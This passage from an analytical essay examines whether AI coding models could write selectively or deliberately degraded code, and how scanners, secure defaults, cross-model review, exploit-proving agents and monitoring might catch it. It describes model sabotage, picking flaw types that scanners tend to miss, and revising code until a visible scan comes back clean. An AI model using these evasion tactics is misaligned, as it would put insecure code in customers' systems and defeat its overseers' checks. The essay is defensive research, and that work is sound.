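Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work, and it promotes its own ability to evaluate such models. It also says that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws, which would be important evidence about conventional checks, but it gives no detection rate.

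There is little evidence that Western models lack the effect. *Chinese AI coding tool deepens security risk on sensitive triggers* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the Western models CrowdStrike tested did not show it "in the same way". CrowdStrike published rates for neutral prompts for two of these models but none for prompts with triggers, so readers can't check how large the difference was.

*CIPHER* (2026) varied whether the prompt steered the model towards secure or insecure code, which should affect the result. Across seven models, 76.9% of the outputs were vulnerable with insecure guidance, 74.2% with neutral wording and 71.7% with secure guidance. This 5.2-point range is smaller than the 8.2 points CrowdStrike reports for an irrelevant detail. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't refute CrowdStrike, but it is a reason to want a larger test before accepting that a place name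 has such a strong effect.

### Triggers that nobody tried

A paired test covers only the details on the tester's list. Testing 1,000 details with a strict correction for multiple comparisons would take about 1,250 outputs per detail, or 1.25 million in all, to detect a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike found. Screening in two rounds would reduce that number, but 1,000 details is still a tiny share of what customers might mention in a prompt. A trigger could also be a combination of details that have no effect separately.

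Testers therefore have to guess which details in a prompt might lead to worse code. CrowdStrike concedes that political biases were to some extent "easy to anticipate", and that other models may have different trigger words. A model that writes equally good code for Tibet, Taiwan, the federal government and a local restaurant has passed only for those clients and tasks. It could still write worse code for a customer whose distinguishing detail the testers didn't think to include.

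## Code made worse on purpose

A paired test might show that a model writes worse code for one customer, but it can't show whether anybody intended that. Intent matters to a company that relies on its scanner's measured recall, because somebody who wants a flaw to survive can choose a kind the scanner tends to miss. If that person can also run the scanner, they can keep changing the code until the scanner reports nothing, and a clean report is then only weak evidence that the code has no flaws.

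Each step of this argument depends on what the author knows and can do.

### Choosing the flaw

The tool in the earlier example catches 90% of hard-coded secrets and 20% of missing logins, so its recall is 55% when the two are equally common. An author who knows these rates will leave out the login, which lowers recall to 20%.

An author who doesn't know the rates has to guess. If q is the probability of picking the kind that the tool handles worse, then:

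recall = 20% × q + 90% × (1 − q)

If the author guesses at random (q = 0.5), recall is 55%, the same as for accidents, so in this example intent without knowledge doesn't lower recall. Recall is 34% for an author who guesses right four times in five and 90% for one who is always wrong.

Some of the knowledge is easy to get. MITRE publishes its grades for each weakness, and the rules of free scanners are public. The differences between kinds of flaw can also be very large, as the results for private keys and missing access checks show. But a company's own rules and settings are usually private, as is its reviewers' knowledge.

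### Revising until the report is clean

In the first example of 100 programs, the scanner missed 16 of the 40 flawed ones and gave 70 programs a clean report. What a clean report means depends on what the author did before submitting the code:

| What the author did | Programs with a clean report | Flawed programs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted the code without scanning it | 70 | 16 (23%) |
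| Scanned it first and repaired every reported flaw | 100 | 16 (16%) |
| Scanned it first and revised it until the report was clean, keeping a flaw in each of the 40 | 100 | 40 (40%) |

A company that sees only the final scan can't tell the last two rows apart. The honest author's clean reports reflect real repairs, but the determined author's are no evidence of security.

The last row is a worst case because it assumes the author can always find a version that passes. Even without bad intent, a developer in a hurry may change a line until the warning disappears without fixing the problem, and a coding agent told to deliver a clean scan could do the same.

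Revision also works only against checks the author can see. The company can run a second scanner that the author can't access, or have a person read the code. It can also rescan old code when new rules appear, since the author couldn't have tested the flaw against them.

### Flaws that have to be useful

A saboteur who wants to break into a particular system also needs a flaw that they can reach and that will still work when they try to use it. Before then, other people may edit the code or put the affected page behind a site-wide login. These requirements rule out many flaws that would otherwise be easy to hide.

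A model that only has to give some customers worse code can use any flaw, and it doesn't matter who eventually exploits it, if anyone does. Such a model is harder to constrain than an attacker who needs one particular way into a system.

### The Minnesota patches

Most of the evidence on how deliberate flaws fare in practice comes from flaws planted by people. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers used false names to send deliberately flawed patches (proposed changes) to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They wanted to see whether reviewers would notice. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and reported in May 2021. Sharma (2021), in *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, quotes the board's finding that kernel developers "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch.

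The University of Minnesota counted four patches, one of them valid, and said none got past review (*Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, 2021). The Linux Technical Advisory Board's timeline, as excerpted in Cook's *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), lists five messages. The extra message is dated 4 August, five days before the period the university gives.

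That is a good result for human review, but it rests on only three invalid patches, and stopping all three is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. A patch that reviewers ignore also stays out of the kernel, even if nobody detected its flaw.

Some of the planted flaws may not have been flaws. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, the reviewer error27 (2021) recalls finding other bugs in one patch and then hearing from the researchers that the planted one, a memory error, had gone unnoticed. The reviewer replied that the surrounding code made the error harmless, and the researchers disagreed. If the reviewer is right, the researchers misjudged their own patch, and a study that used their word as ground truth would have wrongly recorded a missed flaw.

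The board also had developers re-read the changes from the university that the kernel had already accepted. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results for all 435:

| Result of the second review | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later change | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
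| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

At least 64 faulty changes, about 15%, had therefore passed the first review, and the university says its researchers submitted them in good faith. This doesn't show whether deliberate flaws are easier to catch than honest mistakes, because nobody counted how many honest mistakes the reviewers had rejected. The kernel developer viro (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, asked for evidence that malice gives a patch "some recognizable features". The claim that malice makes a given flaw harder to see needs evidence too. A reviewer is equally likely to catch the flaw in two identical patches, so intent matters only because an attacker can choose the flaw and has the opportunity to revise it.

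The reviewers were much worse at recognising intent than at rejecting bad patches. In a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader wrote that one reviewer had spent time trying to mentor the false contributor. According to other comments there, the first objections came in November 2020, after the researchers had publicised their own paper. Corbet (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, dates wider awareness to 20 April 2021, eight months after the patches.

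By then, experienced kernel developers who had helped a deceiver were suspecting people who may have been only careless. The university had sent five more patches that month, and they were so poor that a senior developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, assumed the experiment had resumed and asked the community to stop accepting the university's work. The university says those five were sincere. Cook, a member of the board, later agreed that the wording of one accusation should have separated intentional flaws from unintentional ones.

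One reader on LWN pointed out that a real attacker would not have published a paper, and would most likely "never be spotted".

### The xz backdoor

A real attacker came close to succeeding in 2024. xz is a free compression library that many Linux servers load indirectly through their remote login service. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows a contributor called "Jia Tan", who sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and could approve changes by the end of 2022. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published a release containing a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

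Freund (2024), a developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor because logins were slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund, who writes "I am *not* a security researcher", reports that a login attempt took 0.8 seconds with the new version, up from 0.3. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that watches how a running program uses memory, and at first blamed Debian, the Linux distribution on the affected machines.

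According to Red Hat, Freund wrote to Debian's security team on 27 March, 32 days after the release (*Timeline* puts the discovery a day later). The warning became public on 29 March. None of these accounts credits static analysis, secret scanning or code review with the discovery. Red Hat also found no record of the malicious file in VirusTotal, a public service for identifying malware, as one would expect for something new.

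An automated tool, Valgrind, had already flagged errors in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March, more than three weeks before Freund's message, but nobody yet understood what they meant. Jia Tan published a revised release on 9 March, a real case of an author revising malicious code in response to a check. That strategy has a limit, since Jia Tan could read public error reports but could hardly foresee that a stranger would investigate a half-second delay.

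The backdoor reached test versions of several distributions, but not the stable releases of Red Hat Enterprise Linux or Fedora. Developers on another project merged an unrelated change on 5 March. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, that change would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

The xz backdoor slowed the login service's startup by doing extra work each time. Nobody would investigate the shop's staff page for being slow, because a page without a login does less work than one with a login, and MD5 is faster than the functions that should replace it. The xz discovery also can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts went undetected.

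### What is known about models

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a deployed coding model making a customer's code less secure on purpose. The closest candidate involves DeepSeek-R1, but CrowdStrike thinks the model's behaviour was probably unintended.

AI News reports that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of the company's internal coding agent sessions for misbehaviour over roughly five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as "coherent scheming".

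The monitor raised no such alert in at least ten million sessions, so the rate of cases it would recognise is probably below one in three million. This is useful evidence against frequent and obvious sabotage inside OpenAI. It isn't evidence against sabotage that the monitor wouldn't recognise, which may include a weak password hash in otherwise normal code. The sessions also came from OpenAI's own work, so they don't cover customers in groups that a model treats differently.

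Sabotage occurs in experiments because researchers set it up. IT Brief Australia describes a separate OpenAI test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. The latest monitor caught every attempt, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects. IT Brief Australia concludes that over-eager agents have so far been a bigger practical problem than "science-fiction-style intent".

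Cyber Magazine (2026) describes a broader study by Anthropic, which tested models from six developers for covert sabotage and other misconduct. The researchers built simulated workplaces in which misconduct could plausibly cause harm, and looked for "interesting failures". This is a sensible way to learn what a model might do, but because the situations were designed to elicit misconduct, the results are a poor estimate of how often a model misbehaves when given an ordinary request, such as building a staff page.

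A lack of public reports about deliberately degraded code is only moderately reassuring. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. But the scheme is voluntary, and a developer without one may never publish what it finds.

Customers could find deliberate flaws without learning that they were deliberate. Suppose a model plants 20 flaws and the scanner has only a 20% chance of reporting each. If the chances are independent, the probability that the scanner reports at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The developer who reads that report will see a flaw such as a missing login check, fix it, and have no reason to suspect sabotage. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against crude sabotage than against a model deliberately making already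 imperfect code slightly worse.

### One more untrusted contributor

If nobody can read intent from code, perhaps companies shouldn't try. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues for treating all models as possible insider threats, like employees with access to important systems, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Companies have managed this risk for decades by establishing who the actor is, limiting what it may do, and logging what it does.

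He repeated the argument in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, adds a comparison with banks, which don't let an analyst sign for the treasury account merely for being brilliant, because capability and authority should be judged separately.

There are good reasons for this position. Open-source projects accept code from strangers every day, and the kernel's reviewers kept out the invalid Minnesota patches without knowing that anyone was deceiving them. A company can block a hard-coded password without knowing why it was there. Models are also easier to test than human insiders, because a company can run paired tests on them using hundreds of near-identical tasks, which an employee would notice and refuse to do.

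Microsoft sells AI coding tools and security products, so the advice suits its business, but that doesn't make it wrong.

A bigger weakness is that most insider controls limit access and actions, while a model can degrade code without exceeding its permissions. A model that may only write code for the staff page, and may not touch the customer database, can still leave out the login. The log will record every line it wrote, including the call to MD5, but somebody still has to recognise the problem. The most relevant of Nadella's principles here is that no model should be "responsible for verifying its own work". A company that follows it still has to rely on the same checks whose recall is in question.

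Deterrence is also weaker for a model than for a person. An employee who plants a flaw risks dismissal or prosecution, and the kernel developers stopped trusting the Minnesota researchers' whole university. A company can stop using a model, but it isn't clear that this prospect would affect the code the model writes.

### One model in many companies

Jia Tan needed more than a year to gain the right to approve changes in one project, whereas a coding model can be in use at thousands of companies on the day of its release. CrowdStrike cites a survey in which up to 90% of developers used AI coding tools in 2025 and argues that any systemic flaw in such a tool is therefore "both high-impact and high-prevalence".

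Sharing a model makes it more likely that many companies are affected at once. Suppose 100 companies each have an independent 1% chance of having a bad contributor. On average one company is affected, and the chance that all of them are is practically zero. If they instead share one model that has a 1% chance of being bad, the average is still one company, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are affected. This is a strong reason for the "model diversity" that Nadella recommends, although using several models helps less if they learned from the same data.

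Cleaning up would also be harder. The kernel community needed 85 developers to re-read the Minnesota changes, about five each, and the board reported roughly two weeks after the affair became widely known. A company that lost trust in its coding model might have 10,000 changes to re-read, which would take about 2,000 people at that rate. It could use another model instead, but the result would depend on how well that model detects the flaws.

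Scale also helps defenders. If thousands of companies use the same model, one of them may employ someone like Freund, and a single discovery can protect everyone else. After Freund reported the xz backdoor, 48 organisations worked on it together, and the affected distributions withdrew the bad versions as soon as the news was public.

That benefit depends on the flaw reaching people who will investigate it and share what they find. The xz backdoor slowed logins for Freund, who wasn't its intended victim. If a model writes worse code only for one group of customers, everyone else will find nothing unusual in their own code, however carefully they inspect it.

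## What a layered defence needs to add

Several checks together catch more flaws than one, but usually fewer than their separate detection rates suggest, because the checks often catch the same flaws.

### Why detection rates can't simply be multiplied

On GPT-4o's code, CodeQL found 34% of the flaws and Semgrep 54%. If their results were unrelated, both would miss a flaw 0.66 × 0.46, or about 30%, of the time, and running both tools would catch 70%. But Firouzi and Ghafari also give a recall of 30% for the tools' "agreement", which they define as the intersection of the two sets of reports. Both tools therefore caught the same 30% of the flaws, and the total has to count those only once:

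34% + 54% − 30% = 58%

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep raises recall by only four percentage points. The combination catches about 17 more of the 421 flawed samples than Semgrep alone and produces about 30 more false alarms.

For any two checks A and B, the formula is:

recall(A or B) = recall(A) + recall(B) − recall(A and B)

The share of flaws that survives every check is the share the first check misses, multiplied by the share of those survivors that the second check misses, and so on. Semgrep missed 46% of the flaws. CodeQL missed 66% of all flaws, but about 91% of those that Semgrep missed. A company choosing a new check should therefore test it on flaws that its existing checks have missed.

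Two tools can tend to miss the same flaws even if they work independently on each kind of flaw. Suppose two tools each catch 90% of hard-coded secrets and 20% of missing login checks. Together they catch 99% of the secrets but only 36% of the missing login checks, or 67.5% of all flaws if the two kinds are equally common. Each tool misses 45% of flaws overall, so multiplying their miss rates would wrongly predict that together they catch about 80%. If someone deliberately leaves out login checks, the two tools catch only 36% of those flaws, so a third tool of the same type would help much less than a method that is good at finding them.

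### Defaults that remove the choice

The easiest flaw to deal with is one the model has no opportunity to write. Suppose the shop's web framework refuses every request unless the code marks a page as public or names the roles that may open it. If the model omits the login check on the staff page, nobody can open the page, and the developer notices when they first try it. Without that default, the same omission leaves the page open to everyone and causes no visible problem.

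The other two flaws have similar remedies. The program can fetch the database password from a secrets store, a service that keeps credentials outside the code. For staff passwords, the company can provide one approved function that already uses a slow hash with a suitable number of rounds. With a standard login component, the model doesn't have to write its own session management, which DeepSeek-R1 left out of the web application it wrote for CrowdStrike.

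A model can still get around these defaults by marking the staff page as public or calling MD5 directly. But it then has to write something a simple rule can match, such as a "public" label or a hash function outside the approved module. Defaults help detection mainly because scanners are much better at finding code that shouldn't be there than at noticing missing code.

Defaults don't determine who should have access to what. A page can require a login and the right role but still let a branch manager freeze accounts at another branch. Defaults also take work to introduce, especially in an old application, where developers have to label every page.

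There is little direct evidence on how much defaults reduce flaws in AI-written code. The platforms that made new applications public by default show how much harm a bad default can do. Some indirect evidence also suggests that models cope well with ready-made replacements, such as an approved password function. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, a scanner's warning about Python's standard XML parser, which has a safer substitute, did more good than harm with two of three models. Warnings that required the model to restructure its code mostly helped only the strongest model.

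### Rules and tests for one project

A company can add scanner rules that enforce its own conventions. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova give the example of a checkout page that accepts a tip. One part of the program reads the tip from the web address and checks that it isn't negative, but the part that charges the customer reads it from the body of the request. A customer who sends two different values can pass the check and still be charged a negative tip.

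Built-in scanner rules don't model the difference between the two places. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova propose that the whole program read user input through one approved function, with a short rule that reports any other way of reading it, instead of trying to detect every such mismatch. They also show a rule that requires each page's code to declare where its input comes from. The shop could use a rule of the same form to require every page to declare who may open it. They advise simplifying code that is too complicated for such rules.

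Rules like these check only that a declaration exists. To check that it is right, the shop needs tests that log in as each role and try to do what that role shouldn't be able to do. Testing 40 pages with five roles and a visitor who isn't logged in takes 240 requests, which a computer can repeat on every commit. Testing the staff page as either a visitor or an ordinary customer would catch the missing login check.

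Most of the work is deciding the right answer for each of the 240 cases. The person who decides should not simply ask the model that wrote the pages, because it could omit the same case from the tests that it omitted from the code. Writing the answers down also helps the other checks, since reviewers and automated tools often miss access flaws because they lack this information. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws such tests catch in AI-written applications, but a correct test will fail on an open page regardless of why the model left it open.

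### Review by another model

Language models are better than most scanners at finding ordinary flaws. In the ten small C# projects that Gnieciak and Szandala tested, all three language models found more of the 63 flaws than any of the scanners did:

| Reviewer | Flaws found, of 63 | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 87% | 19 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 83% | 18 | 74% |
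| Mistral Large | 48 | 76% | 13 | 79% |
| Snyk Code | 42 | 67% | 15 | 74% |
| CodeQL | 21 | 33% | 5 | 81% |
| SonarQube | 13 | 21% | 2 | 87% |

GPT-4.1 found 13 more flaws than Snyk Code with the same precision. The test favoured the models somewhat, because their instructions listed the types of flaw to look for, including most of those in the projects. The models also never gave the right line numbers, which Gnieciak and Szandala chose not to penalise. Some of the false alarms were warnings that a library was out of date when the project used the newest version.

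These are old models and tiny projects, but other work supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which seven models consistently beat leading static analysis tools at finding security defects during code review.

A model can even recognise many of its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this with 89 programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, asking the model that wrote each program to review it. The models identified 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. The test included no sound code, so it doesn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms, and a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

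The remaining 21% are the reason to consider a reviewer from another developer. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents should replace human inspection, concedes that a model family may fail to flag the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. The paper recommends approving a change only after several agents, possibly based on different models, agree on it.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much a different model adds. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. Ten of the pieces were Python code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviewers saw the finished work without the conversation that produced it.

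| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 | 37% |
| One by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 64 | 43% |
| Two by Claude | 64 | 43% |
| One by each model | 85 | 57% |

A second Claude review found only eight more errors, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer in this run, so the larger gain may not be due only to using a different model. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete results, the mixed pair found 57% of the errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%. That difference could easily be chance, so a company might do almost as well by using the better reviewer twice.

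The two models' reviews weren't independent either. If they had been, the mixed pair would have found about 64% of the errors. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The pair of reviews in the headline result did unusually well, and the mixed pair scored between 45% and 57% in other combinations of runs. The program that matched reviewers' comments to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, which may have understated Claude's results. The errors were also general defects, not specifically security flaws.

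One type of planted error, missing functionality, resembles the missing login. Claude found 19% of these errors and GPT-5.4 found 21%. False alarms were also common. On code, only 47% of Claude's comments and 36% of GPT-5.4's matched a planted error, although some of the others may have identified real defects that weren't planted.

A reviewing model can also make code worse if it is allowed to rewrite it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had each model revise its own and the other's solutions without running them.

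| Writer | Reviewer | Correct solutions | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 |

When GPT-5.5 revised Claude's solutions, it repaired three and broke 13. Using Claude alone was cheaper and slightly more accurate than having Claude review GPT-5.5's solutions. These results concern correctness, not security, but they are a good reason to have the reviewing model report problems rather than change the code.

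The case for using a second developer's model as the reviewer is stronger when the worry is degraded code. That model is less likely to react to the same trigger as the model that wrote the code, and the company can withhold the customer's name from it. The two models need separate origins, not just different names, because CrowdStrike found much the same biases in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses.

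Nobody has measured how well one model catches flaws that another has planted to evade review. *The End of Code Review* warns that code can contain text meant to manipulate the reviewing agent, and that companies must treat this as a serious threat. The reviewing model should therefore not be able to approve a change on its own.

### Agents that prove a flaw

A reviewer's suspicion is easier to act on when somebody has shown that an attack works. Pourleyli and colleagues used agents that confirmed 120 of 394 suspected weaknesses in files that had passed two scanners. The agents found partial evidence for 20 more, failed to trigger 208, and couldn't judge 46 in the test environment. A developer who reads only the confirmed reports has fewer than a third of them to review.

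Six of the confirmed weaknesses were missing authorization. The scanners had not reported that flaw or weak password hashing in any file, so the agents covered kinds of flaw that the scanners had missed. But a failed attack doesn't show that the code is safe, because the agent may have chosen the wrong attack.

The agents used 96.3 million tokens in all:

| Stage | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|
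| Reading 654 files, five times each | 24.6 million | 38,000 per file |
| Attacking 394 suspected weaknesses, five times each | 71.7 million | 182,000 per weakness |
| Total | 96.3 million | 803,000 per confirmed weakness |

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the run would cost about $96, or 80 cents per confirmed weakness. That is cheap compared with a developer's time, but the test used a small model on small, separate files. Pourleyli and colleagues recommend using such agents selectively, after cheaper checks have narrowed the search. The shop could reserve them for changes that involve logins, passwords or payments.

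Real applications are much harder. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents on 132 access and business-logic flaws from real open-source software. They removed names and other details that might let a model recognise a program, and limited each attempt to 20 minutes and $5. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, found the flaw in 23% of its attempts. It succeeded 20% of the time with only the running application and 27% when it could also read the source code.

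At a 23% success rate and up to $5 an attempt, finding a flaw costs at most about $22 on average. But all six agents together found only 63 of the 132 flaws, fewer than half. Even with two newer models added and an hour and $50 per attempt, only eight of 160 attempts on ten of the unsolved flaws succeeded. The providers' safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra, so a company may first need the provider's permission to use the strongest models for this.

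When Yang, Xu and colleagues restored the software's name for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%, so some of the agents' apparent skill depends on memorised information about well-known programs. The shop's new staff page has no public history, so the lower figure is the better guide. That figure understates the agents' ability in one respect, because they got no credit for finding a different real flaw.

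These results are far below those in ProjectDiscovery's test, in which its own agent found all 21 serious flaws. The most common reason for failure, which explained 35% of the unsuccessful attempts, was that the agent didn't work out who should be denied what. A company can give the agent a list of what each role may do, so that it doesn't have to guess the rules before testing them. Nobody has measured how much this would improve the results.

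### Feeding the scanner's reports back to the model

Many companies will want the model to repair what the scanner finds. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* describes an efficient way to do this. The scanner runs after each new line. When it reports a problem, the system deletes the code from that line onwards and shows the model the warning before the model continues writing.

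With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this method raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4% on one set of 73 tasks, and the model wrote 1.7 times as many tokens as before. A more conventional method, in which the model finishes the program and then repairs it repeatedly, reached 66.2% but used 9.8 times the original number of tokens. When the model criticised its own work without a scanner, the share was 63.5%. Much of the improvement may therefore not depend on the scanner.

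That was the most favourable case. The tasks had been chosen because scanners flagged their solutions. On a second set, where tests decided which programs were secure, scanners flagged only 4% to 6% of the working but insecure programs, so there was almost nothing to feed back. Two older Qwen models did not improve significantly on any of the three sets of tasks.

The models also acted on some false alarms. One scanner rule flags any server that accepts connections from any address, but the tasks in the third set required exactly that. Although the instructions were to put the task first, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, and many of the applications stopped working. A company should therefore remove warnings that conflict with its requirements before they reach the model.

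Measuring the benefit by the scanner's alerts greatly overstates it. On the favourable tasks, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and raised no alert rose by 47 percentage points, while the share that worked and were secure rose by 12. Security was judged by a language model, which agreed with each of two human experts about 73% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. In 9% to 12% of the cases where a warning had interrupted the model on these tasks, the final program worked and no longer set off the rule but was still insecure. The remaining weakness may have been a different one, so this doesn't mean the model hid anything.

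All of this assumes the model is trying to fix the problem. A model trying to keep a flaw could use the feedback to revise the code until the report was clean, so the company should run at least one check whose results the model never sees.

### Testing the model and recording what it wrote

To find out whether a model writes worse code for some customers, a company should run paired tests with the details its own prompts contain, such as its name, country and industry. It should run them before adopting the model and again after each update, because a result for one version may not hold for the next.

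Judging the code accounts for most of the cost. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, a test for a gap the size of CrowdStrike's needs about 1,400 programs if the judge is wrong 9% of the time. Writing them at 450 tokens each takes about 0.6 million tokens, while having a model read each one as thoroughly as Pourleyli and colleagues' first agent did would take about 53 million. A large company could afford that, but it is probably excessive for the shop, which would do better to rely on tests published by a larger customer or an independent institute.

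The company should also record the model that wrote each change, its version and its standing instructions. If someone later discovers that a model writes worse code under certain prompts, the company can find the affected changes without re-reading everything. It can also use the record to sort scan reports by model and customer. Keeping the record takes almost no effort if the coding tool adds these details to each commit automatically.

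Such a record may not identify the exact model version. Song's data list the model requested for each review but don't confirm which version the provider ran. A company that uses a model through an online service has the same problem unless the provider identifies the exact version. The company can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, as CrowdStrike did.

### Monitoring after release

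Some flaws will get through, and monitoring can limit how long they stay open. The simplest measure for the shop is to request every known page each night without logging in and raise an alarm if a private page opens. This would also catch a page that was safe at release but became public when the server's settings changed. Logs can reveal a visitor who reads thousands of customer records, although by then the visitor may already have copied the data.

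Konstantinov and Iarlykanova say that companies typically find login bypasses only at this last stage, through monitoring or hired attackers. Unusual behaviour can also expose a deliberate flaw, as slow logins did with the xz backdoor. Monitoring is much less useful for finding weak password hashing, which a company has to look for in the code.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance already covers much of this, though mostly for other purposes. NIST's framework for secure development recommends secure default settings, reuse of well-tested components, code review, testing of the running program, and records of where components came from. NIST's 2024 companion document for developers of generative AI treats human-written and AI-written source code the same, on the assumption that all code needs checking before use.

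That is a sensible starting point for ordinary flaws, but it doesn't address selective degradation.

In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners published guidelines for secure AI systems that come closer. The guidelines recommend that organisations document their models and prompts and watch for sudden or gradual changes in a system's behaviour. But they are written for people who build and operate AI systems, so an organisation that only uses a coding assistant might not think they apply to it. CISA's separate "secure by design" campaign supports the first addition above, since it urges software makers to ship products with safe defaults and eliminate whole classes of flaw.

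Comparing the code a model writes for different customers is the only one of these additions that directly tests for selective degradation, and none of these documents calls for companies to do it.

### How strong the evidence is

In the table, "measured" means that a test result has been published, even a disappointing one. "Argued" means that there is good reason to expect an effect but no test of it, and "unknown" means that the available evidence and arguments are inconclusive. A measured result for ordinary flaws can support a rating of "argued" for selectively degraded code, but not for deliberate flaws.

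| Addition | Ordinary flaws | Selective degradation | Deliberate degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Project rules and role tests | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Review by another developer's model | Measured | Argued | Unknown |
| Agents that prove a flaw | Measured | Argued | Unknown |
| Scanner feedback to the writing model | Measured, with mixed results | Unknown | Argued, and possibly harmful |
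| Testing the model before use and after updates | Measured | Measured, with mixed results | Unknown |
| Recording which model wrote what | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Monitoring after release | Argued | Argued | Argued |
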